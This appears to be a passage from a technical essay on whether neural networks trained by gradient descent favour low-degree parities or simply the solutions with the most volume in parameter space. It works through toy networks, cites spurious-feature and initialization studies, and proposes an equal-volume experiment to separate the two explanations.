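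The preference is not universal. Fully connected networks with four hidden layers and networks in the mean-field regime both kept part of the higher-degree term. Large learning rates could increase that part. The learning rate does not affect the volume of any solution, so volume alone can't explain that increase.

The architecture can matter even more. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The task was to learn the product of the first two of 16 bits, without any added information about position. α averaged 0.55 when the first bit was always +1 and -0.02 when the second was. Adding information about position reduced the 0.55 to 0.17. But this kind of transformer treats the positions differently, so moving the fixed bit may change both the gradient signal and the volumes.

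*On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) found that several effects weaken the preference for low-degree solutions when inputs can take more than two values. The preference remained clear when the values were roots of unity, complex numbers spaced evenly around a circle, of which +1 and -1 are the simplest case.

### A small network in which the explanations disagree

Abbe and colleagues also proved a low-degree result for certain linear networks. If an input never varies in training, its coefficient in the learned function approaches zero as the starting weights shrink. A network with three weights is enough to compare this outcome with random draws.

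Suppose a network outputs b + uvx₂, x₂ is always +1, and the label is always 4. The network fits whenever b + uv = 4. The lowest-degree fit is the constant function, with b = 4 and uv = 0.

If all three weights start at 0.001 and r is the remaining error, 4 - b - uv, then gradient descent with very small steps increases b at rate r, u at rate vr, and v at rate ur. Since b rises by less than 4 in total, the integral of r over the whole run is less than 4. The weights u and v therefore grow by a factor of at most e⁴, or about 55. Their product ends at about 0.003, so gradient descent finds almost exactly the constant function.

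Suppose we draw the three weights from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 0.001 and keep only the draws that fit almost exactly. Such draws are extremely rare, and nearly all of them lie close to a fit with the smallest b² + u² + v². This sum is 16 for the constant function but only 7 for b = 1 and u = v = √3, which is the minimum and is unique except that the signs of u and v can both be flipped. The draws we keep therefore give functions close to 1 + 3x₂. On the unseen value x₂ = -1, this function equals -2, whereas the network trained by gradient descent outputs about 4.

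Here gradient descent reaches the low-degree function, even though functions with a large x₂ term take up almost all the volume. The weight b receives a strong gradient immediately, while u and v are too small to amplify each other before the error disappears. If the label had been 1 or less, both methods would have favoured the constant function. Agreement on one target is therefore weak evidence that gradient descent favours the functions with the most volume on other targets.

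The example is tiny and has neither weight decay nor noise. If both were added in the right proportion, training would eventually reach the same distribution as the random draws. So the two explanations can also imply different times to stop training.

### Easy features beside harder ones

In practice, easy features often agree with the label on most examples but not all. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) tests this using inputs that contain a core feature, which determines the label completely, and a simpler spurious feature, which correlates with the label. In one version, the spurious feature is a parity of four inputs and the core feature is a parity of ten. In the other, both features are staircase functions converted to two values by a threshold, and the spurious one has degree 7 while the core one has degree 14.

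The two parities differ in both degree and leap, while the underlying staircases both have leap 1 and differ only in length. Comparing the parity and staircase versions could therefore help separate the effect of leap from that of degree. Volume remains a confounder, because computing a longer function usually fixes more of the weights.

If a spurious parity of four inputs matches the label on 90% of the examples, its correlation with the label is 0.8. With 100 inputs in total and constants ignored, its first gradient signal is about 0.8 × 100^(-3/2), or 0.0008. For a core parity of ten inputs, the signal is about 100^(-9/2), or 10⁻⁹, so SGD should find the spurious parity well before the core one. But the spurious parity is wrong on a tenth of the examples, so with unlimited data only the core parity reaches zero error. The spurious parity may still change how long training takes to find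 the core one.

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) studied similar choices in fully connected networks and small transformers. Each feature was the parity of half the bits in its own block. Paren varied the size of each block and how often its feature matched the label. The following results are for a transformer trained on one block of 18 bits whose feature always matched the label.

| Training examples | Steps | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
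|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 10,000 | 99.3% | 53.7% |
| 8,000 | 10,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% |
| 80,000 | 10,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% |
| 80,000 | 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

The transformer fit a training set of 2,400 examples but scored close to chance on new inputs. With 80,000 examples and the same number of steps, it also scored close to chance on new inputs, but it had not fit the training set. It fit the larger set when trained for more steps. Test accuracy alone would not distinguish the two failures.

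Training can strongly favour a parity over memorisation in both kinds of network. With a block of 16 bits, they learned the parity perfectly from 8,000 examples, even though there are 65,536 possible inputs and so at least 2⁵⁷⁵³⁶ functions that fit those examples. This result doesn't show whether volume in parameter space or the path of training was responsible.

Paren then combined five easy parities, each correct on 60% of the examples, with a harder one that was always correct. If the easy parities' errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right only 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both networks reached about 99.9% training accuracy, but they struggled to use the hard parity when its block had ten or more bits, so they must have fitted much of the training set in a way that didn't generalise. When the easy blocks had only two bits each, the networks began to struggle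 when the hard block had 14 bits.

With fresh examples at every step, the fully connected network used the hard parity more successfully than before, but the transformer often did worse. Volume can't explain the transformer's failure here, because only a function that uses the hard parity has zero error. With 8,000 examples, signal strength and volume both remain possible explanations, because a larger block gives a weaker signal and its parity probably has less volume.

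Training does not always lead networks to use the easier feature. With just two parities in the data and blocks of up to 12 bits, both networks learned to use the more reliable parity if they had at least 80,000 examples. With noisy labels, the transformers were less likely to memorise, but they had more trouble with large blocks. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformers also had about 35 times as many weights, a different learning rate and more regularisation. All the networks used Adam or a variant, so the results may not hold for plain SGD.

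### The same function from different hidden units

Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, studied the choice between internal solutions that compute the same function, in a network with one hidden layer and no biases. The inputs are Gaussian and the target is linear, for example x₁. Two units can compute it as

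(x₁)₊ - (-x₁)₊.

With four units, there are other exact solutions, such as

½[(x₁ + x₂)₊ - (-x₁ - x₂)₊ + (x₁ - x₂)₊ - (-x₁ + x₂)₊].

None of these four units points along x₁, but their x₂ parts cancel. Infinitely many such solutions exist for every width of four or more. The gradient at each solution is zero on every example, so SGD started at one would stay there.

Tsikouras and colleagues proved that SGD from small starting weights ends up close to a different kind of solution, in which every unit points almost exactly along x₁ or against it. Both layers train together on a fixed training set, one example at a time. While the output is still close to zero, nearly all of the gradient comes from the label. On average, it pulls each unit's incoming weights along x₁ or against it, depending only on the sign of the unit's output weight. The unit's current direction doesn't matter because changing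 x to -x leaves the product x₁x unchanged but reverses which inputs activate the unit, so the active half of the inputs always contributes half of the total pull. The units turn first and then grow until they fit the target.

The starting weights also determine how much each unit contributes to the solution. For each unit, let G be the average of the starting size of its output weight and the starting component of its incoming weights in the direction it will take. Among units that take the same direction, each unit's final share of the contribution is almost proportional to G². If two such units start with G = 0.0012 and G = 0.0008, they end with shares of about 69% and 31%. In experiments with 4, 16 and 64 units, the logarithms of the predicted and actual shares had a correlation of at least 0.948.

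The aligned solutions have the smallest weights of all exact fits, so draws from a narrow Gaussian would favour them too. Volume could therefore explain the directions, but not why one particular unit gets the larger share, since the volumes are the same in every run. So, at least for linear targets and small starting weights, the solution a run reaches is not a random draw unrelated to its starting weights. Averaged over many starts, the shares could still have the same distribution as in random draws.

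Whether a larger network's starting weights still affect it after training depends on the training method. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained image classifiers from starting weights of different sizes. In a nine-layer network trained with a small learning rate and batches of 128, SGD fitted more than 99.5% of the training images in every case, but accuracy on new images fell from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 hardly changed the gap.

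These networks normalise the outputs of their layers, so the size of the weights should hardly affect random draws, as in the experiments by Peleg and Hein. Volume is therefore a poor explanation for the 26.5-point gap. Under the same conditions, the gap was only 4.3 points for Adam. SGD with a larger learning rate and strong weight decay reduced it to 0.3 points, and a well-tuned version of SGD removed it and reached 94.2%. However, a training method whose results don't depend on the size of its starting weights doesn't necessarily sample by volume. It could have a strong bias towards one kind of solution and reach it from every start.

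### Equal volume and unequal leap

To separate the explanations, an experiment needs two functions that fit the same training data and have the same volume, one of which gradient descent finds much more easily. We can get equal volumes by exchanging inputs. In a fully connected network whose starting weights all have the same distribution, x₁x₂x₃ and x₄x₅x₆ have the same volume because they differ only in how we number the inputs.

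The training data can then make one product easier to find. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ each be +1 with probability 0.75, so their mean is 0.5. Let x₄ and x₅ be uniformly random, and set

x₆ = x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅.

Then x₄x₅x₆ always equals x₁x₂x₃, and either product can serve as the label. The label times x₁ equals x₂x₃, which averages 0.25, and the label times x₂ or x₃ has the same average. The label times any one of x₄, x₅ and x₆, or times the product of any two of them, averages zero.

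| Property | x₁x₂x₃ | x₄x₅x₆ |
|---|---|---|
| Fits every training example | yes | yes |
| Volume | V | V |
| Average of label times one of its inputs | 0.25 | 0 |
| New inputs to find at once | 1 | 3 |

With nine further uniform inputs, there are 16,384 permitted strings of 15 bits, few enough for training to cover them all. Exchanging the two groups of three inputs leaves this set of strings unchanged and alters only their frequencies. The weights that fit the whole set are therefore perfectly balanced between the two products.

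After training, we can test the network on strings where the products disagree. If volume determines the solution, the network should favour neither product on average over many runs, and it might compute a mixture of both. If the gradient signal determines it, the network should compute x₁x₂x₃, and swapping the two groups in the data should reverse the result. The networks must fit every training string exactly, because a network that has some training error could fit the more common strings better even if volume determined the solution.

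The curriculum experiments of Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi come close to this design, since changing the order of the examples affected the outcome but left the volumes unchanged. But each experiment used a single target and did not include two solutions of equal volume. The results on learning rates and on the size of starting weights have the same limitation. They show that changes to training can affect the outcome even when the volumes stay the same, but not that training favors the function with the smaller leap when the volumes are equal.
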